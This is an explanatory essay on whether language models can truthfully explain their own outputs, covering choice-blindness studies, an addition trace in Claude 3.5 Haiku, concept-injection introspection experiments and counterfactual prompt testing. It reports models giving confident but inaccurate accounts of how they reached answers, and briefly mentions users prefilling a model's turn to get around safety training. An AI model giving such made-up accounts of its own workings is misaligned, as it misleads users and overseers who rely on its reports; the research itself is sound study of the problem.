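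Participants noticed the exchange at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including those who said later that they had noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26%. Participants were no better at spotting the exchange when the two faces looked very different. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

When people didn't notice that they had been given the wrong photograph, they gave reasons as readily as they did for their real choices. Raters who didn't know which trials involved a trick found no difference in how emotional, detailed or confident the two sets of explanations were. Some of the reasons could only have come from the wrong photograph. For example, a participant who had chosen a blonde woman might say the reason was her dark hair.

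Other reasons must have come from the original choice. One participant, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said she had chosen the woman because she was smiling. This explanation didn't fit the photograph in front of her, which is good evidence that it drew partly on the real choice. Most explanations fell between these extremes. A remark about a nice nose, for example, could apply to either face.

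Explanations of real and false choices look alike, so a listener can't tell them apart by how they sound. Johansson and colleagues mention a more radical conclusion, that people may confabulate even when nobody has tricked them and that truthful reports are the ones that need special evidence. The similarity doesn't establish this, since a forged banknote may look exactly like a real one even though most banknotes are real.

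Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the exchange and were too polite to mention it. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) later made it easier to object. In *The right face at the wrong place*, they ran the task on a computer with 80 participants and gave them a button labelled "I actually prefer the other face". Participants still accepted the wrong face in 77% of the trials where the computer had exchanged the faces, and pressed the button in only 1.6% of the trials where it hadn't.

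Vogel and colleagues also tried the reverse, making the mouse cursor veer away from where the participant was aiming but then showing her the face she wanted. Participants rejected that face in 59% of trials and were very confident that they preferred the other one. They seem to have inferred which face they had chosen from where the cursor went. In a later round, they were also less likely to choose the face they had originally preferred, which is hard to explain as politeness. When the faces were simply swapped, however, the experiment found no significant change in later choices. Vogel and colleagues rely on earlier studies to argue against politeness in that case. In those studies, people's preferences did shift, and their wish to please was unrelated to choice blindness.

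An experimenter can do something similar to a model with a prefill, by putting a word into the model's turn and then asking the model why it wrote that word. The method works with people and models because the experimenter knows something about the choice that the explanation may get wrong. Readers should look for such knowledge in any study of models' explanations.

### How Claude said it had added

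In March 2025, researchers published a trace of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, added 36 and 59. One set of components estimated that the total was near 92, while another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. The model combined these results to get 95, rather than using the method children learn at school.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. A trace of this longer conversation showed the same parallel routes as before.

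In this case, the researchers had independent knowledge of the computation. They also checked that one of its components did what they thought. The component for 6 + 9 helped the model predict a date of 1995 in a journal reference, and when they replaced it with the component for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

The model made this mistake because training taught it to add and, separately, taught it how people explain addition. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people, too, may explain themselves with rules that their culture supplies. Carrying the one does show that 95 is correct, and someone who asks "How did you get that?" may want just that, so the reply justified the answer even though it wrongly described how the model reached it.

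This example is one sum by a model that Anthropic has long since replaced, and the tracing method captures only part of what a model computes. The example shows that a model can do something without being able to describe how it does it, but not how often this happens or whether current models still give the schoolbook explanation.

### Relief from a tool that did nothing

More recent work has tested what models say about their own condition. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, starts from the idea that an accurate report should stay the same when only the surrounding language changes, a property Szeider calls *semantic invariance*.

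Four models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. With each action, a model had to describe its state in a few words and rate its discomfort from 1, "at ease", to 7, "maximum distress". In some runs, it could also use a tool described as clearing away "processing strain" and restoring a neutral state. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete.

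The models' ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points immediately after they used the tool. In one typical case, Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" (rated 5) to "cautiously optimistic" (rated 3). A neutral tool for checking the system's status lowered the ratings by only 0 to 0.57 points, depending on the model.

Szeider then separated the tool's description from the message it returned. Models that saw the soothing description but got a neutral message reported about as much relief as before. In another set of runs, Szeider told the models that language about strain was cosmetic and that they should rate only their progress on the task. Ratings from Gemini and Grok still dropped after they used the tool, while Opus stopped using it.

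Szeider knew independently that the task remained impossible. None of the 200 runs succeeded, so the lower ratings didn't reflect any progress. This is a good reason for a developer not to use such ratings to judge how a job is going.

The experiment's result isn't evidence that the models misreported their own states. A patient who takes a sugar pill may truthfully say that the pain has eased, and Szeider allows that the tool's description may have worked in a similar way. The description must have affected the models' hidden states, because these depend on all the earlier text. But the experiment didn't examine those states, so it is unknown whether the ratings matched anything in them.

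The idea behind the test can also be applied to reasons, though the ratings themselves aren't reasons. Once the model has written "cursed", an experimenter could make two copies of the conversation. In one, the user says, "I've been reading about shipwrecks. Why did you choose a curse?" In the other, she says she has been reading about plagues. Neither remark can have influenced a word the model had already written. If the model says in one copy that it was thinking of shipwrecks and in the other that it was thinking of plagues, it has taken its reasons from the user's remarks.

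### Explaining a wrong guess

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026), Lee did ask models for their reasons. Six models were given three short answers that students had written for extra credit in a college biology exam, about what happiness is and whether they were happy. The models had to match the answers to their writers, a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The boy's answer was formal and cautious, while the 45-year-old wrote about ice hockey tickets. In 603 sessions, Lee then told the models who had written what and asked what had led them to their original guesses, whether right or wrong.

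The table shows how the models did when Lee gave them no information about where the answers came from. Guessing would get a third of the matches right. The last column gives the number of explanations, across all 603 sessions, that contained a word beginning with "stereotyp-".

| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Explanations that mentioned stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
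| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate and most confident model, and its explanations were the most self-critical. It began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. Lee concludes that such explanations are better understood as "a genre of plausible text generation" than as a readout of how a model reached its judgement.

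That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Lee knew the writers' ages, and so which guesses were wrong, but didn't measure what had caused the guesses. DeepSeek may well have relied on a stereotype about how teenagers write, in which case its explanation was accurate. A model that relied on stereotypes more than the others, and reported doing so more often, would produce the same results. People can also do a task badly and know exactly what they are doing wrong.

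The confessions aren't evidence of self-knowledge either. Once DeepSeek had learned that a 17-year-old wrote the formal answer, it could infer from the text, as anyone else could, that the formality had probably misled it. Nisbett and Wilson's standard requires its explanations to be more accurate than an outsider's, and Lee's study doesn't include outsiders' explanations for comparison.

When Lee told Claude Fable 5 that the answers came from "a community-college biology final", its accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. That description must have influenced some of its guesses, much as position influenced the shoppers in the stocking study. Lee's published counts don't show how often Fable mentioned the description when it explained those guesses.

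The study used only three texts on one topic, and Lee counted words with software instead of having several people judge what each explanation meant. When the study came out, Lee was still seeking the writers' consent to use their answers this way.

Neither Lee nor Szeider asked a model about something it had made up. A model's explanation of an invented detail, such as a curse on an imaginary sextant, is even harder to check than its explanation of a wrong guess about a writer's age, because there is no right answer to compare the detail with.

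### Why a sensible reason proves little

The shoppers' reasons for preferring one pair of stockings made sense, and so did Claude's account of its addition, but a reason can make sense without having influenced the result. A language model produces words largely because they fit the preceding text. When a user asks why the sextant is cursed, the model will tend to produce a reason that fits sextants, ghost stories and her request, whether or not that reason influenced the choice of the word "cursed".

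Some made-up figures show how little a coherent explanation adds. Suppose the user thinks there is a 30% chance that the model's explanation will name the real cause. Suppose also that an explanation that names the real cause is coherent 99% of the time, and that any other explanation is coherent 95% of the time. After reading a coherent explanation, she should put the chance that it is right at

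0.3 × 0.99 / (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.31.

Her estimate has risen by one percentage point. On the same figures, an incoherent explanation should change it much more, lowering it to about 8%. If the model's explanation is that it chose a curse because she had asked for a love story, and she hadn't, she can reject that explanation at once.

Chacón Sartori (2026) makes a similar point in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, using the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and satisfying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. Training rewards models for text that people find convincing, so we should expect the models' explanations to be lovely whether or not they are likely.

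Chacón Sartori tested models on two technical jobs. When the models tried to improve how a compiler turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, their changes succeeded more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. When they adjusted the settings used to train a machine-learning system, their explanations were right more often than their changes succeeded, by 30 points. The explanations were coherent on both jobs, so a reader couldn't have told from their quality which changes would work or which diagnoses were correct. Chacón Sartori doesn't claim that the same gaps would appear in other fields.

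Getting the same coherent explanation from the model 20 times doesn't help much either, because a habit from training could produce the same wrong answer every time.

But coherence matters a great deal for a reason within the story, because the user can judge that reason only by how well it fits what the model has already written and whether it improves her ghost story.

Coherence is also evidence about what caused the output when an explanation fits facts that the model couldn't have used to compose it. Suppose the model says that it chose a curse because the request contained the words "ghost story", and that it would otherwise have given the sextant a hidden compartment. An experimenter can test that prediction by removing those words from the request and running it many times. Chacón Sartori also holds that a good explanation must correctly predict what happens when someone intervenes.

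The participant who praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman gave this kind of evidence without any prediction, because her reason suited the face she had chosen rather than the one in front of her. A model could give similar evidence. If an experimenter had found "plague" in its hidden states at the word "cursed", and the model later said that it had been thinking of a plague ship, nobody could attribute the answer to how well plague goes with a brass sextant.

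## Can a model look back at what it was doing?

Some researchers think that a model could never give evidence of this kind, because it has no way of looking back at how it produced a word. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, calls a model's accounts of its own output "exoplanations", because they stand outside the output and can see no deeper into it than the text. The argument goes like this:

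1. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model writes the explanation by predicting tokens, just as it wrote the output.
2. An explanation of how the output came about must draw on whatever produced it, such as the training data, the weights or the hidden states.
3. The model can't draw on any of these when it writes the explanation.
4. So the explanation can't reflect how the output came about.

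The first premise is true. Sarkar adds that asking for the object and the reason in one message makes no difference. The request for a reason might then influence which object the model picks, but the model would still write the reason the same way it writes everything else.

Experiments can test the third premise. It is right about the training data, since the model has no record of it, but doubtful about the hidden states, which the model can still use when generating later tokens. Sarkar states the premise as a condition (*if* the model has no access to this information, its explanation can't reflect it) and cites studies in which models consistently failed to explain their own output accurately. Such failures suggest that models don't use the information, but they don't suggest that models are unable to use it.

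To find out whether they can, an experimenter can alter the earlier hidden states, leave the text alone, and see whether the explanation changes.

### What would count as introspection

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, ran several tests like this for *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He first set four criteria for a model's description of its own state, and a remark about the sextant could fail any of them.

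- *Accuracy.* The description must be true. The model fails if it says it was thinking of shipwrecks when it wrote "cursed", but its hidden states represented plague.
- *Grounding.* The description must depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The shipwreck answer fails if the model worked it out from the text, even if its hidden states did represent shipwrecks. Lindsey's own example is a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because training taught it to.
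- *Internality.* The state's influence on the description must not pass through words the model has already written. If the model has written three paragraphs about drowned sailors and then says that the sea was on its mind, anyone who had read those paragraphs could say the same.
- *Metacognitive representation.* The model must register that it is in the state before it reports it. Suppose it begins, "When I wrote that, I was thinking of", and leftover activity in the hidden states makes "drowning" the likeliest next word. The finished sentence may be accurate, grounded and internal, but until the model wrote the last word, nothing in it represented the fact that it had been thinking of drowning.

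A self-report that meets the first three criteria is introspection in the sense used here. The fourth criterion is a further requirement, and Lindsey doesn't claim to have demonstrated it directly. He looks for indirect evidence by asking questions whose answers the state couldn't produce by itself. An impulse to write "drowning" can lead a model to complete a sentence about drowning, but it doesn't explain why the model would say yes when asked whether it notices an unusual thought.

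### A word the model didn't choose

Lindsey's method is *concept injection*, which means adding the vector for a known concept to a model's hidden states to see whether its reports change. To get the vector for "bread", he recorded the hidden state just before the model answered the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average of the states for other words:

*v*(bread) = *h*(bread) − average *h*(other words).

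He could then replace a hidden state *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the injection. The injection adds no words to the conversation.

One of his experiments comes close to asking a model, "Why did you say that?" It combines an injection with a prefill and has five steps:

1. The model reads a sentence and an instruction to say what word comes to mind.
2. The experimenter fills in the answer himself with a random word, such as "bread".
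3. He asks the model whether it meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude Opus 4.1 typically says that it was an accident.
4. He runs the same conversation again, but adds the vector for "bread" to the hidden states at the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled word.
5. He asks the same question. The model now calls the word an accident less often. In the published examples, it says that it meant the word, and it gives a reason why the word came to mind.

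The model's denial in the third step proves little by itself. "Bread" is an odd reply to a sentence that has nothing to do with food, and the model could tell by working out from the text what it would have said. But the text in the fifth step is the same, so "bread" should look just as odd there. The model's answer changes because its earlier hidden states have changed.

Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether each reply denied meaning the word. To check that the effect depended on the injected word matching the prefilled one, he also tried injecting the vector for another random word. He then tried injecting the matching vector later, while the model was reading the question about whether it had meant the word. This had no similar effect. For the model to accept "bread" as the word it meant, the concept had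 to be in its hidden states before the word appeared, not just when it answered.

The injection worked at a layer slightly more than halfway through Opus 4.1. It didn't work at the layer about two-thirds of the way through, which gave the best results in Lindsey's other tests of whether models can report injected concepts. He infers that the model has several mechanisms for different tasks rather than one general ability to inspect itself.

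The mechanism may be simple. By the end of the instruction, the model has computed a prediction of its next word. When it later has to say whether it meant "bread", attention could compare that word with the stored prediction. Lindsey suggests that such a check would help a model detect when users insert text into its responses, which they sometimes do to get around its safety training. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and many other Claude models showed it to a lesser degree.

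The model's answer about whether it meant the word is therefore grounded. In the untouched conversation it is also accurate, since the model didn't write "bread". After the injection, the answer is still grounded but false, because the experimenter wrote the word both times. Similarly, a thermometer held over a candle responds to the heat around it but gives the wrong temperature for the room.

But the model made up its reason for saying "bread". Lindsey had paired the words and sentences at random and put the concept of "bread" into the hidden states himself. The model could detect traces of the concept in its earlier states, but not of a train of thought from the sentence to the word, because there hadn't been one. In one published example, it gave its made-up reason confidently. In the "bread" example, it noticed that its reason was strange and backed away from it, though any reader of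 the text could have noticed the strangeness too.

So a model can correctly say that it meant to write a word and still make up the reason. This matters for the sextant, because a user who sees the model correctly say that it meant to write "cursed" may more readily trust its explanation of why.

Random words also make the model's task easy. If someone prefilled "The sextant is divorced", the model would probably deny choosing the last word. But if they prefilled "haunted", which the model had given a probability of 0.20 in the earlier made-up example, the word would fit the stored prediction fairly well, and the model might accept it and explain why it had chosen it. Participants in the choice blindness experiments did the same with photographs they hadn't chosen. They had to tell apart two faces that were both believable choices, so a model that rejects a random word like "bread" hasn't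 shown that it knows its own choices better than people do.

### Noticing a planted thought

In the prefill experiment, the model answers a question about a word it appears to have written. In another experiment, Lindsey asked models more directly about their hidden states. He told them that researchers could inject thoughts into their processing, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. On some trials he injected the vector for one of 50 words, starting just before the question and continuing while the model answered.

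A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said that it detected a thought, named the right concept, and reported the detection before it mentioned the concept. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly released models never claimed to detect one.

The order in the last requirement matters because a model can read its own words. After one injection at a late layer, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and then wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters". It stopped, called this odd, and correctly reported an injected thought about amphitheatres. The report failed the internality criterion because the model could have inferred the thought from what it had already written.

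On most trials the model did not detect the injected thought. Sometimes it denied having one, but the injection had plainly influenced its wording. With "ocean" injected, it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean was calm. When the injection was too strong, the model could write about the concept instead of answering the question.

Lindsey also checked whether injections simply make a model say yes. He asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no, and injecting the same vectors didn't make it say yes more often. In another version, he invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected word without claiming a detection. It still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

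Without the explanation about injected thoughts, the model did much worse. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested any awareness of that concept. Users don't normally tell a chatbot to look for injected thoughts before they ask about its writing, so this result may be a better guide to ordinary conversations than the result with the explanation.

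The models did better when they only had to name a word. Lindsey injected a concept at the tokens of a sentence and then asked what word the model was thinking about. A judge matched each answer to one of ten words, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. Every model did well above that, and could also copy the sentence correctly when asked. Naming the injected word is roughly what a model would have to do to report that plague had been in its hidden states when it wrote "cursed". But the injected concept could have supplied the word directly, as in the "drowning" example, without the model detecting anything about its own state. The Opus models also did much worse when Lindsey removed the instruction to answer immediately.

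The newest model in these experiments, Opus 4.1, came out in 2025, so its 20% is a poor guide to models released in 2026. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models Lindsey tested and did best overall, but among the rest, more capable models weren't reliably better at detecting injected thoughts.

### Mostly apples

Lindsey's main score combines noticing an injection with naming it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) separated the two in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They repeated the experiment on the large open models Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts.

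At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither reported one in the control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer, and Llama at most 12.9%.

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". A model with a vague impression of the injected concept might instead have guessed something related, such as "lake" for "ocean". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when simply asked to name a word. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts.

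Lederman and Mahowald found other signs that noticing and naming are separate. When they stopped the injection just before Qwen answered, it detected almost as many injections as before, but it named the right concept much less often for injections at the middle and later layers. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while the right ones often came later, after an average of up to 43 words depending on the injection layer. They conclude that the model first detects something unusual and then guesses what it is. If the injection continues during the answer, it may eventually push the model towards the right word.

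They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, because the signal that something has happened is real but the explanation is made up afterwards. If a model looked back at the sextant in the same way, it might detect that the curse was unexpected and then make up an explanation from what people associate with sextants. It might say it had been thinking of shipwrecks, which would be a made-up answer like "apple".

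Some of the detections are suspect. At many layers, Qwen was as likely after an injection to say that another model had an injected thought as to say that it had one itself. Even at a layer where it did distinguish itself from other models, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often when asked whether it had an injected thought, so Lederman and Mahowald think some of the detection is genuine. They tentatively conclude that open models can introspect.

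### How a model gets from "no" to "yes"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced what happens inside a model when it detects an injection. They mainly studied Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, using 500 concepts. Lindsey was one of the advisers, so the study is not a fully independent check on his work.

They found a group of components, which they call *gates*, that normally push the model to answer "No". An injection activates a very large number of other components in the layers just after it, each of which responds to a certain kind of change. Together these components suppress the gates, and if the suppression is strong enough, the model answers that it has detected a thought.

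To test this, the researchers injected a concept but reset the top gates to their usual activity. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' suppressed activity into conversations with no injection, the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of cases. The gates therefore affect the report whether or not a concept was injected. Naming the concept depended mostly on different components in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

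Macar and colleagues also have evidence against a simpler explanation, that some concept vectors point in a direction that makes the model say yes. If that were true, a vector and its exact opposite couldn't both trigger a detection. They made vectors from the differences between pairs of concepts that Gemma was good at detecting, and in 23.3% of the pairs, both the vector and its opposite triggered a detection.

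The ability to tell real injections from controls appeared only after the first long stage of training. Before the later stages, Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, still lacked the ability after it was trained to imitate good answers, and gained it when it was trained to favour the better of two answers.

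Later training may also teach models to deny things they could report. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's hidden states that leads it to refuse requests, the model detected 63.8% of injections instead of 10.8%, while its false claims rose from zero to 7.3%. A chatbot's statement that it can't see its own workings is therefore weak evidence that it can't. Sarkar recommends that when a user asks for an explanation, chatbots say they are incapable of explaining their own behaviour. A model trained to say this would say it whether or not it was true, so the disclaimer wouldn't be grounded either.

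The wording of the question also matters. In *Latent Introspection*, the model had to rely on stored states. Macar and colleagues report that its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work. In their own tests, Gemma confabulated when they asked it to write a scene in which an AI reports its internal state, or when they named the experimenter and the AI Alice and Bob. Asking about the sextant in the middle of a ghost story may create similar conditions, but these experiments did not test that.

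### Is noticing something odd introspection?

The checks for a tendency to say yes were important because, in a smaller model, that tendency explained all of the apparent detection. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B in *Detecting the Disturbance* (2026). After they corrected for its usual preference for "no", the model seemed to detect strong injections at the first layer with 97.3% accuracy. They then used the same injections while asking it questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections raised the score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.22 on these questions, about as much as on questions about injected thoughts (3.19).

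But Hahami and colleagues also asked questions that the model couldn't answer just by being more inclined to say "yes". They injected a concept into one of ten numbered sentences and asked the model which one. It was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Both abilities disappeared when the injections were at later layers.

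Finding the altered sentence may be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B a similar task with nine sentences. They also trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model performed at chance. By the end of the base model's training, the classifier scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

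Even before training, when the weights were random, the classifier found the right sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. A network with random weights can't have learned to inspect itself, so the injection must leave a trace that the network's wiring carries forward automatically. A trained model might only have to learn to read this trace. Rubin and colleagues don't claim that a trained model reads the same trace as their classifier, or that their results rule out introspection.

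Conversely, a model can fail to report information that is there. As Rubin and colleagues note, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found that classifiers could recover information about an intervention even when the model's reports were unreliable.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a more basic objection. Lindsey's main experiment had only two kinds of trial, with and without an injection. Something was unusual on exactly the trials where the model's hidden states had been altered, so a model that could detect only that something was unusual would have scored just as well.

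Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", in which the prompt alone pushes the model towards a concept and nobody directly alters its hidden states. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. The researchers conclude that the models were reacting to anything odd rather than monitoring their own states. They couldn't test the Claude models this way, because outsiders can't inject anything into them.

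They argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own representations, a requirement similar to Lindsey's fourth criterion. They point out that a one-line rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state exceeded a certain size. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on the state, but nobody would say the rule was introspecting. They accept that Lindsey defined introspection more modestly, but they object that a phrase like "introspective awareness" suggests the stronger sense.

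The distinction between an injection and an odd prompt hardly matters in the sextant example, since nobody injects anything into an ordinary chat. The user wants to know what led to the curse. If the model can report only that something was unusual, its answer is of little use to her, whether or not it counts as introspection.

### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

Nisbett and Wilson compared people's reports about themselves with outsiders' predictions. People are supposed to have an advantage over outsiders in knowing their own minds, which philosophers call *privileged access*. Researchers disagree about whether models have any.

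They also disagree about whether introspection requires it. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition, on which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause it. Siyuan Song and colleagues object that a model could meet this definition by rereading its own transcript, which anyone else could also read. On their definition, a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Lindsey finds this definition more compelling.

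Concept injection is designed to give the model an advantage over an outsider, who sees only ordinary text in the conversation. In other tests, an outsider can sometimes work out the answer from the text. Singh and colleagues re-examined a test in which researchers had sorted short statements about people's conduct into two groups, based on the model's hidden states as it read them. After seeing some labelled examples, the model labelled new statements with fair success. But the labels mostly matched whether the conduct was wrong, which anyone could judge from the statements. When Singh and colleagues used arbitrary labels that still came from the hidden states, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the more common label.

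The best-known case for privileged access concerns behaviour rather than hidden states. *Looking Inward* (2024) describes training one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether its output would be an even or an odd number, and training a second model to predict the first one's answers from examples of its behaviour. The first model predicted its own answers better than the second model did.

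The second model may have done worse only because it was a different model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested 21 open models on grammar, among other things. In Lindsey's summary of this line of criticism, models are good at predicting any model that resembles them, and each model resembles itself most. The critics found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this similarity explains. Lindsey thinks models do predict themselves better than other models can, because a model shares all its learned concepts with itself, but that this isn't evidence of introspection.

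*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports more favourable results. Its tests are designed to separate a model's knowledge of itself from what an outsider could infer. It finds that leading models have privileged access to their own "policies", meaning how they tend to respond, though performance varied between models and tasks.

*Looking Inward* suggests that a model might predict itself by *self-simulation*, working out internally what it would answer and then reporting on that answer without writing it down. If a user asks, "Would you still have chosen a curse if I'd wanted a love story?", the model could simulate its response to that other request and give her a good answer, which would help her judge whether the words "ghost story" were a cause of the output. But the model wouldn't have looked back at anything it did when it wrote "cursed". A fresh copy of the same model that had never seen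 the sextant could have told her the same thing.

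## Checking explanations and training for better ones

A user who wonders what the model would have done with a different request can make that request and look at the result, instead of relying on the model's prediction.

Suppose she asks why the model gave the sextant a curse, and it replies, "Because you wanted a ghost story." This is an author's reason. If it is right, the model should add fewer curses when nobody mentions a ghost story. She can test that as follows:

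1. She sends her original request 50 times, each time in a new conversation, so that the sextant and its curse aren't already in the text.
2. She sends it another 50 times without the words "for a ghost story", and keeps everything else the same, including the model and its settings.
3. She counts the cursed objects in each batch, having decided beforehand what counts as a curse.

Suppose the object is cursed in 46 of the 50 answers to the original request. If it is also cursed in 44 of the 50 answers to the shorter request, the ghost story made little difference, and the model's stated reason is a poor explanation of the curse. If it is cursed in only 9 of those 50 answers, the ghost story made a large difference, which supports the stated reason.

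These figures are invented, but the arithmetic shows how much such a test can establish. The difference between 92% and 88% is 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 50 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 50) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 points either way. The phrase might therefore have no effect, or it might raise the rate by as much as 16 points. With only 9 curses in the second batch, the difference is 74 points, give or take 13, which is far too large to be luck.

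Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used this method on thousands of cases. In their system, one model answers a prompt 30 times, and a second model looks for something unexpected that many of the answers share. The second model then edits the prompt, collects another 30 answers and counts how many have the same feature. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it alone if the rate moves by no more than 15. By that standard, either of the user's possible results would be clear.

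Some of their cases involved fiction. One model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. In another case, someone asked for a short script to go with a tabloid headline about a *Gilligan's Island* star who gave the crew more than expected. Google's Gemma-3-27B made up an elaborate story about anonymous donations, scholarships and a camp for disabled children. When the investigating model changed "crew" to "fans" in the prompt, the story no longer included charity. If anyone had asked for a reason, a model could easily have generated one, such as giving the story depth, and few readers would have suspected that the word "crew" was the cause.

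### Words and considerations

The test removes words, but an author's reason is a consideration, such as wanting to frighten the reader. "Ghost" may make "cursed" likely just because the two often occur together in the training text. The phrase would then be a cause of the output, but the model wouldn't have added the curse to frighten anyone.

Two more requests would help to separate these possibilities. The first could ask for an object to scare the guests at a Halloween party, which calls for something frightening without using the word "ghost". The second could ask for an object for a story about a ghostwriter who repairs clocks, which contains the word but gives no reason to choose something frightening. If curses are common with the first and rare with the second, the model is responding to what the user wants rather than to a single word. Interpretationists, who credit something with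 intentions when doing so predicts its behaviour well, would count this as some evidence that the model had the reason it gave.

Cues can also combine in ways that the user will miss if she removes them one at a time. Suppose she tests both of the phrases in her request and gets these results, which are again invented:

| What the request mentions | Cursed objects out of 50 |
|---|---|
| A ghost story and an antique shop | 46 |
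| Only an antique shop | 44 |
| Only a ghost story | 45 |
| Neither | 6 |

Either phrase is enough by itself to make curses common, and they become rare only when both are removed. Removing just one changes almost nothing, so if she tests them one at a time, she might conclude that neither matters. "Because you wanted a ghost story" would then be a partly fair answer, since the ghost story would have led to a curse by itself, but it leaves out the shop, which would have done the same.

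A test that changes only one word can also put too much blame on that word. Karvonen and colleagues describe how Gemma explained a piece of code called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it wrongly treated "max" as the upper limit of the numbers the code could produce. When the names were changed to "a" and "b", it made this mistake in 1 of 30. Changing "max" alone made about 83% of its answers right, and changing "min" alone made 93% right, so the mistake depended mainly on having both names together, which an investigator who changed only "max" would have missed.

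*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical of the whole approach. It argues that methods which alter a model's input and compare its outputs aren't suitable for judging its explanations of itself. It adds that even harmless words such as "Please answer this question" can make a model perform worse. This is a problem for the user's test, because her shorter request differs from the original in length and phrasing as well as in subject. She can allow for it by also changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the word "please". If that alters the number of curses as much as removing the ghost story did, she has learned only that the model is sensitive to wording. The test still has a point, though. The explanation "Because you wanted a ghost story" implies that the request made a difference, and it is hard to see how else she could find out whether it did.

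### One curse among fifty

The user asked about one sextant, but even a large difference between the batches only describes a tendency. In the second batch, 9 of the 50 objects had a curse although nobody had mentioned a ghost story, so some of the 46 curses in the first batch would presumably have appeared anyway. If the phrase never prevented a curse, about 9 of the 46 would have appeared without it, and the phrase caused the other 37, or 80%. We can't tell from the counts which group her sextant belongs to.

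A developer who had recorded the random draws could go a little further. Suppose the phrase raises the probability of "cursed" from 0.18 to 0.92 when the software picks the word, and the software assigns the lowest numbers to "cursed". A draw of 0.10 would have selected "cursed" with or without the phrase, while a draw of 0.50 would have selected it only with the phrase. But the software's token order is arbitrary, and a different order could change the answer for the same draw. So there may be no single correct answer about this particular curse, even when there is a good answer about how often the model adds curses to objects in ghost stories.

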